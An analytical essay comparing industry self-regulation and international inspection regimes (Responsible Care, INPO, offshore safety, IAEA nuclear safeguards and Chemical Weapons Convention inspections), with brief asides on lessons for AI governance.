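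In a working paper on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. They used the number of employees as a substitute for output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar non-members. In 2013, they published an estimate from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, which found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this increase offset roughly four years of decline.

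The same economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents, which would be about 15 percent on the same baseline. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods showed a reduction in accidents.

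An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and attracts press coverage, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people. The company therefore has more reason to follow advice about preventing explosions than about reducing emissions. If this explains the difference, a voluntary code can help firms do what already serves their interests, but it can't be relied on to get them to do anything else.

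### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 an executive of the trade association responded to its critics by saying that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members needed an outside auditor to certify that they met the programme's requirements.

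Certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

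The auditors mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, such as procedures for setting targets and correcting problems. A company could pass with an unambitious target. An outside auditor can make a company's claims more reliable, but the audit won't reduce pollution if the standard doesn't require a reduction.

### Why the results differed

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone can't explain why INPO seems to have done better. A shared reputation may even have weakened the chemical programme. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that chemical accidents did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed its new institution. Companies may therefore have got much of the protection they wanted without cutting emissions any faster.

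King and Lenox blame Responsible Care's problems on its lack of sanctions. A member could do very little and still use the programme's name, while a reactor owner with a bad grade from INPO faced pressure from its peers, its insurer and possibly the NRC. They write that INPO twice disclosed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom the shutdown came before INPO's letter, so the leverage INPO gained from the NRC was at least as important as the information it gave the NRC.

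The number of companies mattered too. INPO's 22 chief executives are few enough to meet in one room and know one another's plants. Responsible Care had 160 companies in a far larger industry, and a company that disliked the rules could leave the association and keep making chemicals. Most reactor owners were also local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they competed less and gave up little by sharing what they had learned.

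Rees stressed the importance of the public regulator, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC could close a reactor and had inspectors on site who might confirm what INPO suspected. Environmental regulators also had legal powers over chemical plants, but a company could break its promise to cut emissions further and still be within its legal limits, leaving the regulator with nothing to enforce.

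Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, since nearly all of them favoured INPO. Offshore oil is a third case, in which companies copied some parts of INPO and left out others.

### The offshore copy

On April 20, 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, even for companies uninvolved in the accident. Like reactor owners, these companies learned that a competitor's failure could stop their own work.

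The presidential commission on the spill wanted the industry to create its own version of INPO. Notes from the commission's December 2010 presentation, posted on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), list the new body's features as independent audits, leadership by chief executives, and "real rewards and sanctions". The body was not to lobby and could not be the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association.

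The American Petroleum Institute created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, despite an earlier call for an independent body. According to a later post on Bud's Offshore Energy, the center strengthened companies' safety management and spread useful lessons but fell short in collecting the data needed to assess offshore safety. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* repeated the call for an independent organisation with no advocacy role. The National Academies credited the center with important contributions but said that its tie to a body known for promoting the industry raised doubts about its objectivity. They also proposed requiring membership of every organisation working offshore, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*.

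The center's director defended its record, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*. He said the center was improving its audit tools and collecting data on incidents and near misses for an annual report. Neither activity gives it power over a company that performs badly.

The offshore case suggests that a disaster and a shared reputation are not enough to produce another INPO. It also suggests that INPO succeeded partly because it leaves lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute. The center and Responsible Care both belonged to trade associations, whose job was to defend their members and which therefore had an obvious reason not to criticise them harshly. This conclusion is tentative because no study has compared the center's members with other offshore companies in the way economists have studied chemical plants.

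INPO's advantages may not last as the nuclear industry changes. Competition between owners has grown, and start-ups are designing new, competing reactors. Place told Gallier that INPO had hardly spoken to some of these companies, especially developers of very small reactors. Others worry about their intellectual property, as members of a similar body for AI companies probably would. INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of the developers so that they can talk.

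## Accounting for nuclear material

INPO's evaluators can assume that a plant wants to avoid accidents, but IAEA inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the host country is secretly diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. Most of their work is bookkeeping. Companies keep accounts of their nuclear material, governments pass the accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors visit the plants to check whether the material is there.

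The duty to accept these inspections comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA Safeguards Glossary, 2022). Members may not sell a non-nuclear-weapon state uranium for fuel, or specialised equipment for processing it, unless safeguards cover the material. A power company whose government refused inspections would therefore struggle to buy fuel.

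### The material balance

The accounts treat a plant as one or more areas with measured entrances and exits. The operator records what goes in and out, and about once a year measures everything inside. The calculation is then

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 390 kg at the end, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or it may be stuck in the pipes or mixed with waste. It may also never have existed, because the operator overestimated a delivery. The difference can also be negative.

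Accounting is simple at most power reactors because inspectors can count the fuel, which comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers. (AI chips, which some people want to track in a similar way, can also be counted.) But counting is not enough if the owner is prepared to cheat. The IAEA lists ways to do so, including dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection.

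Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of what they count. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the owner has emptied four of them. If inspectors measure 50 cans, they have about a 69 percent chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. They would have to measure 87 for a 90 percent chance. If they then seal the store and the seal is intact at the next visit, they can skip most of this work.

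### How much, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and aims to detect a diversion within a set time:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual detection goal |
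|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

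These figures are less exact than they look. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the numerical goals come from an advisory group's 1977 recommendations, which the IAEA accepted as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The 8 kg allows for losses in manufacturing, but the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a more advanced design needs less.

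The detection goals have a more serious weakness. A country that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the bomb parts in ten days, perhaps three weeks before the next inspection. The ten-day estimate depends on the country having already built and tested everything else the bomb needs, which would take years and might give it away. But inspectors most need to catch countries that have prepared carefully, and it is reasonable to assume that those countries would have done this work.

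### A plant too big for its books

Accounting works worst at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates the plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. No one can count a liquid, so the operator has to measure volumes and concentrations. An error of 1 percent, which is good for a plant of this kind, amounts to

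8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

or ten significant quantities.

If the IAEA investigated every discrepancy of 8 kg, it would be investigating honest plants almost constantly. Suppose the 80 kg is the standard deviation of the annual balance, and the IAEA investigates only when more than 132 kg is missing. An honest plant would cause a false alarm about one year in 20. If the owner took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The owner would have to take around 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the IAEA to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss from the accounts.

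More frequent accounts help detect a sudden theft. About 670 kg passes through the plant in a month, and a 1 percent measurement error on that is less than 7 kg. But the owner could take a little every month instead. If an instrument always reads 1 percent too low, the monthly errors add up to the same 80 kg by the end of the year.

Japan's much smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how long such discrepancies can last. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant's accounts were 206 kg of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. A few months later it cut the figure to 59 kg after attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. No evidence of theft emerged, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

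The IAEA therefore also watches the routes by which plutonium could leave plants like these. Cameras cover the places where workers move it, instruments record the levels in the tanks, and seals show whether anyone has opened a store. Inspectors checked Rokkasho's pipework against the drawings while it was still visible, because a hidden pipe would let plutonium bypass all the measurements downstream. These precautions make diversion harder, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the accounts.

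### What industry got in return

West German and Japanese companies objected strongly to safeguards while governments were negotiating the treaty in the 1960s. They were developing reactors and fuel plants for export, and they feared that foreign inspectors would pass their methods to competitors. They also thought the treaty would put them at an unfair disadvantage, since it required no inspections of their rivals in the United States and Britain. Some West German politicians disliked the treaty for other reasons, including national status, so the companies' complaints can't explain all of the West German government's reluctance.

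In December 1967, President Johnson responded to the complaint about unfairness by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer within days. The offers put little burden on either country's industry, because the IAEA had no urgent reason to spend money checking civilian plants in countries that already had nuclear weapons, and it has inspected only a few of them. But American and British companies could no longer tell customers that they alone were free of inspectors.

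The companies' fear of espionage influenced how inspections were done. Researchers at the Karlsruhe nuclear centre in West Germany, led by the physicist Wolf Häfele, proposed measuring material at a few key places in a plant, using instruments as much as possible. The IAEA's model agreement, published in 1972, adopted much of this approach. It limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and required the IAEA to protect commercial secrets. A government could reject individual inspectors and keep especially sensitive drawings in its own country, where the IAEA could examine them.

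The agreement even limited the inspectors' time. For a plant handling plutonium, the maximum routine effort is generally

30 × √E person-days a year

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, measured for plutonium in kilograms. A plant handling 8,000 kg could expect at most about 2,700 person-days, equivalent to seven inspectors present every day of the year. A plant four times as large would face only twice as much inspection. A company could therefore work out the heaviest burden it might face before it built anything.

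Protection of secrets and a say in the design of the safeguards mattered most in this bargain. The companies also depended on governments for enriched uranium, and they had little commercial stake in what the treaty banned because none of them sold nuclear weapons. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The bargain has lasted well with industry. The IAEA now works with companies to design safeguards into new nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

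### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the routine inspectors had not entered. When inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away from another site, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

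Iraq had left this programme out of its accounts, so better accounting would not have exposed it. The limits that industry had won in 1972 were part of the reason it went undetected, since inspectors at a strategic point had no routine right to inspect neighbouring buildings. But the IAEA already had the legal power to request special inspections elsewhere. It had not used that power to search for hidden plants, and it had little information about where to look.

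Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the most important changes in the history of safeguards came after 1991. Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked whether a country's declaration was correct. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether declarations were also complete, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A country that adopts the protocol has to report to the IAEA on its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. The host can still protect commercial secrets through managed access, which chemical inspectors also use.

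Countries don't have to adopt the protocol, but those that do can earn lighter routine inspections. If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material anywhere in the country, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and can then inspect some declared plants less intensively. By June 2026 it had reached this conclusion for 75 countries and was evaluating 63 others that had the protocol in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Plant operators therefore benefit when their government gives inspectors access to places unrelated to their plants.

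The IAEA does all this with modest resources. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to a Xinhua report citing an IAEA video. In 2024 its inspectors covered more than 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations, according to the IAEA, so the average site gets two or three visits a year. The regular safeguards budget is somewhat over €150 million a year, less than twice what Britain spent on its nuclear safety regulator in 2022.

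### Iran's missing uranium

Inspectors can verify only what a government lets them see. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States soon joined in. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That much uranium contains up to

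440.9 kg × 0.60 = 265 kg of uranium-235

or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA believes that over 200 kg of the enriched uranium remains at one site, but it doesn't know how much survived in total.

Iran has refused to let inspectors into the bombed plants ever since, even though it signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for inspecting all its declared sites (IAEA, 2026). By November 2026 the only site inspectors had visited in the latest quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 within a month. It had been unable to verify ten times that amount for 17 months.

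Iran's ambassador to the IAEA has called safe access to the sites "materially impossible" because of the attacks, while the president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle remains. Pezeshkian's offer makes the ambassador's explanation less convincing, because a diplomatic agreement would not remove the rubble at the sites. Another plausible reason for Iran to refuse is that inspectors who located the uranium might also help an enemy bomb it, but Iran still has a legal duty to admit them.

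On September 9, 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the board's last such report, in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran didn't comply. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and because either can veto a resolution, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the council unlikely.

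## How the chemical industry came to accept weapons inspections

Chemical weapons inspectors watch a far larger industry than the small, specialised one the IAEA inspects, because thousands of ordinary factories make or use substances that can also go into poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention has covered these factories since 1997, and inspectors from the OPCW, which verifies compliance with the treaty, now visit about 200 of them a year. American chemical companies lobbied for more spending on chemical weapons in the 1960s, but they later helped write the inspection rules and campaigned for the treaty in the Senate.

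### Twelve tonnes of thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in inks and textile dyes. It is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. In the 1980s a Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered thiodiglycol to Iraq, which used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rebarber, 1994), a Heritage Foundation paper that opposed the treaty, describes the case.

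The plant's manager must first find out which of the treaty's three schedules lists the chemical, because the schedule determines how much the plant can make before it has to declare its work or admit inspectors. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that governments also want to know about plants making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could make weapons or their ingredients.

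| Category | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close ingredients with almost no other use | 100 grams for most permitted purposes | All declared sites | 11 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial uses | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with wide commercial uses | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
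| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

The inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). A few especially toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 have much lower thresholds. The UK government (2025) tells British companies to declare amounts above 100 kilograms, or above 1 kilogram for one of them.

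At 12 tonnes, the thiodiglycol plant is over the 1-tonne threshold, so the company has to tell its government how much it made last year and expects to make next year. The government passes this on to the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires the government to report the country's total production, use, imports and exports of each Schedule 2 chemical, with the trade broken down by country. If Belgium reports selling 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol to India and India reports buying only 3, the OPCW can ask both countries what happened to the other 2 tonnes.

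The plant is also over the 10-tonne threshold, so it can expect its first inspection within a year of its first declaration, according to *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the company instead made 9 tonnes at each of two plants, it would have to declare both, but neither would face routine inspection. The national totals would still include all 18 tonnes.

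The thresholds are suited to detecting military programmes, which need large quantities, but they would do little to stop a small group of terrorists. In 1995, a sect killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground by releasing a few kilograms of nerve gas.

### Routine visits

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant, and the inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours. Government officials escort them. The manager describes the plant, then the inspectors walk through it and compare its records with the declaration. They may also ask for samples. They want to confirm that the declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals. At the thiodiglycol plant, they might check that the 12 tonnes went to makers of ink and dye and look for traces of mustard gas in the equipment.

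Before the visits become regular, the government and the OPCW normally negotiate a facility agreement, which sets out where inspectors may go at that plant and what they may see. The company can point out its trade secrets during the negotiations. The International Council of Chemical Associations' *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2008) explains that modern control rooms have made this more important. Their screens and computer records show the temperature, pressure and timing of each reaction. This information can prove that a plant made an ordinary product, but it may also reveal how the company makes it.

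### Challenge inspections and managed access

Any member state can also request a surprise visit, known as a challenge inspection, to this plant or anywhere else in the country. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

During the negotiations, the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. According to Rebarber, it later accepted a British proposal for managed access, which lets a site protect its secrets as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. Staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict what the inspectors test for in their samples. They may also limit which inspectors enter an area.

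Suppose the thiodiglycol plant has a secret catalyst in a neighbouring building, and inspectors want to know whether the building contains mustard gas. The manager could cover the control panel and let them take a sample, which they would analyse with an instrument set to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists. The inspectors would get their answer without learning how the catalyst works.

These protections also help a government that is cheating. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours more, so it may have five days to move equipment and clean pipes. It would find it difficult to remove every trace of a nerve agent in that time, but it could drive away a truckload of shells in one night.

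### From supplier to opponent

In the 1960s, by contrast, American chemical companies promoted higher spending on chemical warfare and lobbied against ratifying the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

The Vietnam War made military work a liability for chemical companies. Dow made napalm, an incendiary weapon, and in 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations when its recruiters visited American campuses. American forces also sprayed Vietnam with Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with the poison dioxin. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, and in 1984 seven companies agreed to pay $180 million, including about $83 million from Monsanto. By then, chemical waste had forced families from their homes at Love Canal in New York State, and the Bhopal disaster followed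 later that year.

The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began working with American negotiators on a chemical weapons treaty in the late 1970s. In September 1989 chemical makers from around the world endorsed a ban. The following year Occidental Chemical and Mobay refused to sell the US Army thionyl chloride, an industrial chemical it needed for a new nerve gas shell. Officials considered forcing them to supply it, but in May 1990 President George H. W. Bush offered to stop producing the new weapons as part of an agreement with the Soviet Union.

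### Why the companies changed sides

The industry's need to repair its reputation best explains the timing. Companies could tolerate their military connections while the public took little notice of them, but after Vietnam those connections threatened the rest of their business. Monsanto, which paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement, also employed Will Carpenter, whom the trade association's president later named as one of the leaders of the association's work on the treaty. The companies' refusal to supply the Army also supports this explanation, because no treaty yet required it and they risked angering their own government.

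This explanation has limits. Work on the treaty began several years before Bhopal and the Agent Orange settlement, so those events can only have strengthened a change already under way. Few members of the public followed the negotiations, so companies may have cared less about winning admiration for their help than about avoiding blame if their products turned up in another country's weapons, as thiodiglycol had in Iraq.

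The chemical industry had little money to lose by changing its position, because chemical weapons had little commercial value. American chemical companies made products worth $27.7 billion in 1960, when the military was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on research into chemical and biological weapons. But the industry already had little at stake when it lobbied for that spending, so the low stakes don't explain why it stopped lobbying.

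Trial inspections help explain why companies accepted visits to their ordinary plants as well as the ban. *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that the trade association ran seven full trials at chemical plants to find out whether the rules would protect trade secrets. Companies also tested the declaration forms. The trials gave them evidence about the cost of inspections while they could still ask for changes, and the final treaty included the confidentiality annex. If companies had stayed out, diplomats would have written the rules without them, while the United States still held that inspectors should be able to go anywhere.

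The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay out. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, as the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains. Since 2000 they have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries require a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. The American government had insisted on these restrictions to pressure countries that refused to join. By 1997 it looked as if the restrictions might hurt American companies instead, because the treaty was about to take effect and the Senate had not approved it.

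The trade association estimated that staying out of the treaty would endanger $500 million to $600 million a year of trade, less than 0.2 percent of the industry's annual sales at the time, which exceeded $365 billion. But most companies faced only a short form and a small chance of inspection, so even a modest loss of trade could easily outweigh the burden of joining. The trade limits are therefore a good explanation for how hard the industry campaigned in 1997, but they don't explain well why it had changed sides long before the treaty's text was final.

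Four of the eight conditions of acceptance were clearly present by the end: a shared reputation, little commercial stake in the banned product, protection for companies' secrets along with a role in designing the inspections, and a worse alternative. Companies did not stand to gain any relief from liability. Critics in the Senate claimed that a fifth condition, an advantage for large companies over small ones, was also present.

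### The Senate fight

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty. On April 15, 1997, two weeks before it was due to take effect, he held a hearing on what it would mean for business. The record of the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearings shows how much the two sides disagreed about basic facts.

Helms and his main witness, the magazine publisher Steve Forbes, said the treaty could burden as many as 8,000 American companies. Forbes's list included brewers, textile makers and manufacturers of ballpoint pen ink. The Clinton administration expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee them, brought the three-page form that more than 90 percent of them would use, mainly to report an address and a rough level of production.

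The critics were wrong about how many companies the treaty would affect. Senator Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the rules exempted breweries, plastics makers, oil refineries and several other industries. Wayne Spears, a pipe manufacturer who testified, had no obligations under the treaty.

The treaty's opponents had a better argument about competition. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, had told the committee that big companies cope well with regulation and that it can keep smaller rivals out of the market. Helms added that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had only 191 members. Its president, Frederick Webber, replied that a third of them had sales below $100 million. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association also supported the treaty, and its 260 members were typically small businesses, according to *Business backs the CWC*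 by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rumsfeld's argument can apply to many regulations, but having to fill out a three-page form does little to keep smaller companies out of a market.

The risk of espionage was more serious. Ralph Johnson, an executive at Dixie Chemical in Houston, accepted that the paperwork was manageable, but he worried that a visitor could copy his company's processes just by seeing its equipment and operating temperatures. Biden agreed that the concern was legitimate. He and Reinsch answered that Dixie made only unlisted organic chemicals, so it would face no inspections for at least three years. After that, OPCW inspectors would visit at most 20 such American sites a year. If about 1,900 sites were eligible, an average site's chance of a visit would be

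20 / 1,900 = 1.1 percent a year

or about once in 95 years. Reinsch also promised to help companies like Dixie negotiate an agreement that kept inspectors away from their secrets.

Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubted that such protections would work in a challenge inspection. In a government trial at a plant that made rocket propellant, researchers had taken samples outside the building and worked out classified details of the ingredients and the process. Her laboratory had also found that the inspectors' analytical instrument could still reveal such information after cleaning. She added that an inspector might hide a sampling device in a ballpoint pen. Reinsch said that escorts had procedures to limit what the instrument revealed, but this didn't answer her point about secret samples.

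Eleven years later, the International Council of Chemical Associations wrote that "no major issues have arisen" over the OPCW's protection of business information. The council represented companies that would have had good reason to complain about leaks, so this is strong evidence that routine visits didn't cause major ones. It doesn't settle Bailey's argument, which was about challenge inspections and military secrets.

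The constitutional objection concerned searches without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the authorities to show probable cause to get a criminal search warrant. Forbes argued that the government couldn't do this for a challenge inspection if the country requesting it gave no reasons, and would then have to break either the Constitution or the treaty. Reinsch replied that most companies would consent and that the government would always get a warrant if a company refused. This commitment protected the companies but left open what would happen if a judge denied the warrant.

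Webber told the committee that his association had started with many of the same worries about the treaty. Its top priority had been protecting confidential information, and he thought the association had succeeded. He was angry at suggestions that companies supported the treaty so they could sell dangerous chemicals to hostile governments. The association's board had just signed a letter to Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott saying the benefits "far outweigh the costs." An executive of Sterling Chemicals was among the signers, but Bailey had brought the committee a letter of concern from the same company, so opinion inside the industry was less united than Webber's testimony suggested.

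The Biotechnology Industry Organization, which later opposed similar inspections for biological weapons, also supported ratification.

The Senate approved the treaty on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. It attached 28 conditions, including one that required a warrant for any inspection that a company refused. Another barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Both houses then passed bills to let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and this power became law in 1998.

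Amy Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that other governments would copy these exceptions. She also noted that the chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted the treaty's original inspection measures. On these points, Congress gave companies more protection than their own trade association had thought necessary.

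### Nearly three decades of inspections

In July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last in any member state's declared stockpile. The declared stockpiles had held more than 72,000 tonnes, according to Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. In January 2026, about 25,000 munitions that Japan abandoned in China had still not been destroyed.

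The treaty has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it, so the trade limits now affect few customers.

The treaty has also cost less than its opponents predicted. Rebarber expected the OPCW to need at least $500 million a year, and Forbes put the cost to taxpayers at up to $200 million. The OPCW's recent budgets have been roughly €85 million. But a small budget limits what inspectors can do. They visited 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 visits for 2026. In March 2026 the OPCW warned that it might not complete the planned visits because of rising travel costs and worsening security. Its members have agreed to pay for 241 visits in 2027, which the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* describes as a return to an earlier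 level.

No routine inspection is publicly known to have caught a commercial plant making chemical weapons. The inspections may have deterred companies and governments, or there may have been nothing to find, and the results alone can't show which. Guidance from Britain's energy department (DESNZ, 2016) describes the visits as a way to build confidence that is also meant to deter violations. The International Council of Chemical Associations agrees that they build confidence but says their purpose is not to detect violations. It wants governments to pursue suspected cheating through challenge inspections instead of making routine visits stricter.

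However, no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. A government that asked for one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could face a request in return. The industry has therefore accepted routine inspections on the understanding that challenge inspections, which have apparently never been used, will deal with serious suspicions.

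The proven violations have come from governments, above all Syria's. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under international pressure, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the weapons Syria declared. But the declaration was false, and only seven of the 26 questions the OPCW raised about it had been resolved by March 2026. OPCW investigators have also found reasonable grounds to blame Syrian government forces for several attacks. Most recently, they concluded that a military helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

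Some of Syria's attacks used chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's three schedules. The treaty bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. But closer inspection of chemical plants would have done little to prevent a government from misusing such a common product.

Inspectors got much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. But when they went to a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were, then said the next day that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. In May the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) reports that Syria's new government corrected the old declaration in June. Inspectors watched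 the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August.

Evidence from Ukraine also points to violations. OPCW experts confirmed that several battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The experts did not say who had used it, but a Ukrainian government investigation blamed Russia in November 2026, and Britain endorsed that conclusion in DESNZ's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain also accuses Russia of poisoning people with Novichok nerve agents, which Russia denies. Britain wants the OPCW to identify who was responsible for the attacks in Ukraine, but its director-general said in March that member states would first have to give the OPCW that authority.

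## Why the biotechnology industry resisted weapons inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members can only take their suspicions to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped lead the signing of the treaty, then secretly built the world's largest germ weapons programme. According to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS and veterans of the drug industry, defectors said the programme had employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, and Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had also made germ weapons.

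Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in January 1995. American drug companies spent years trying to limit it, and in July 2001 the US government rejected the draft altogether.
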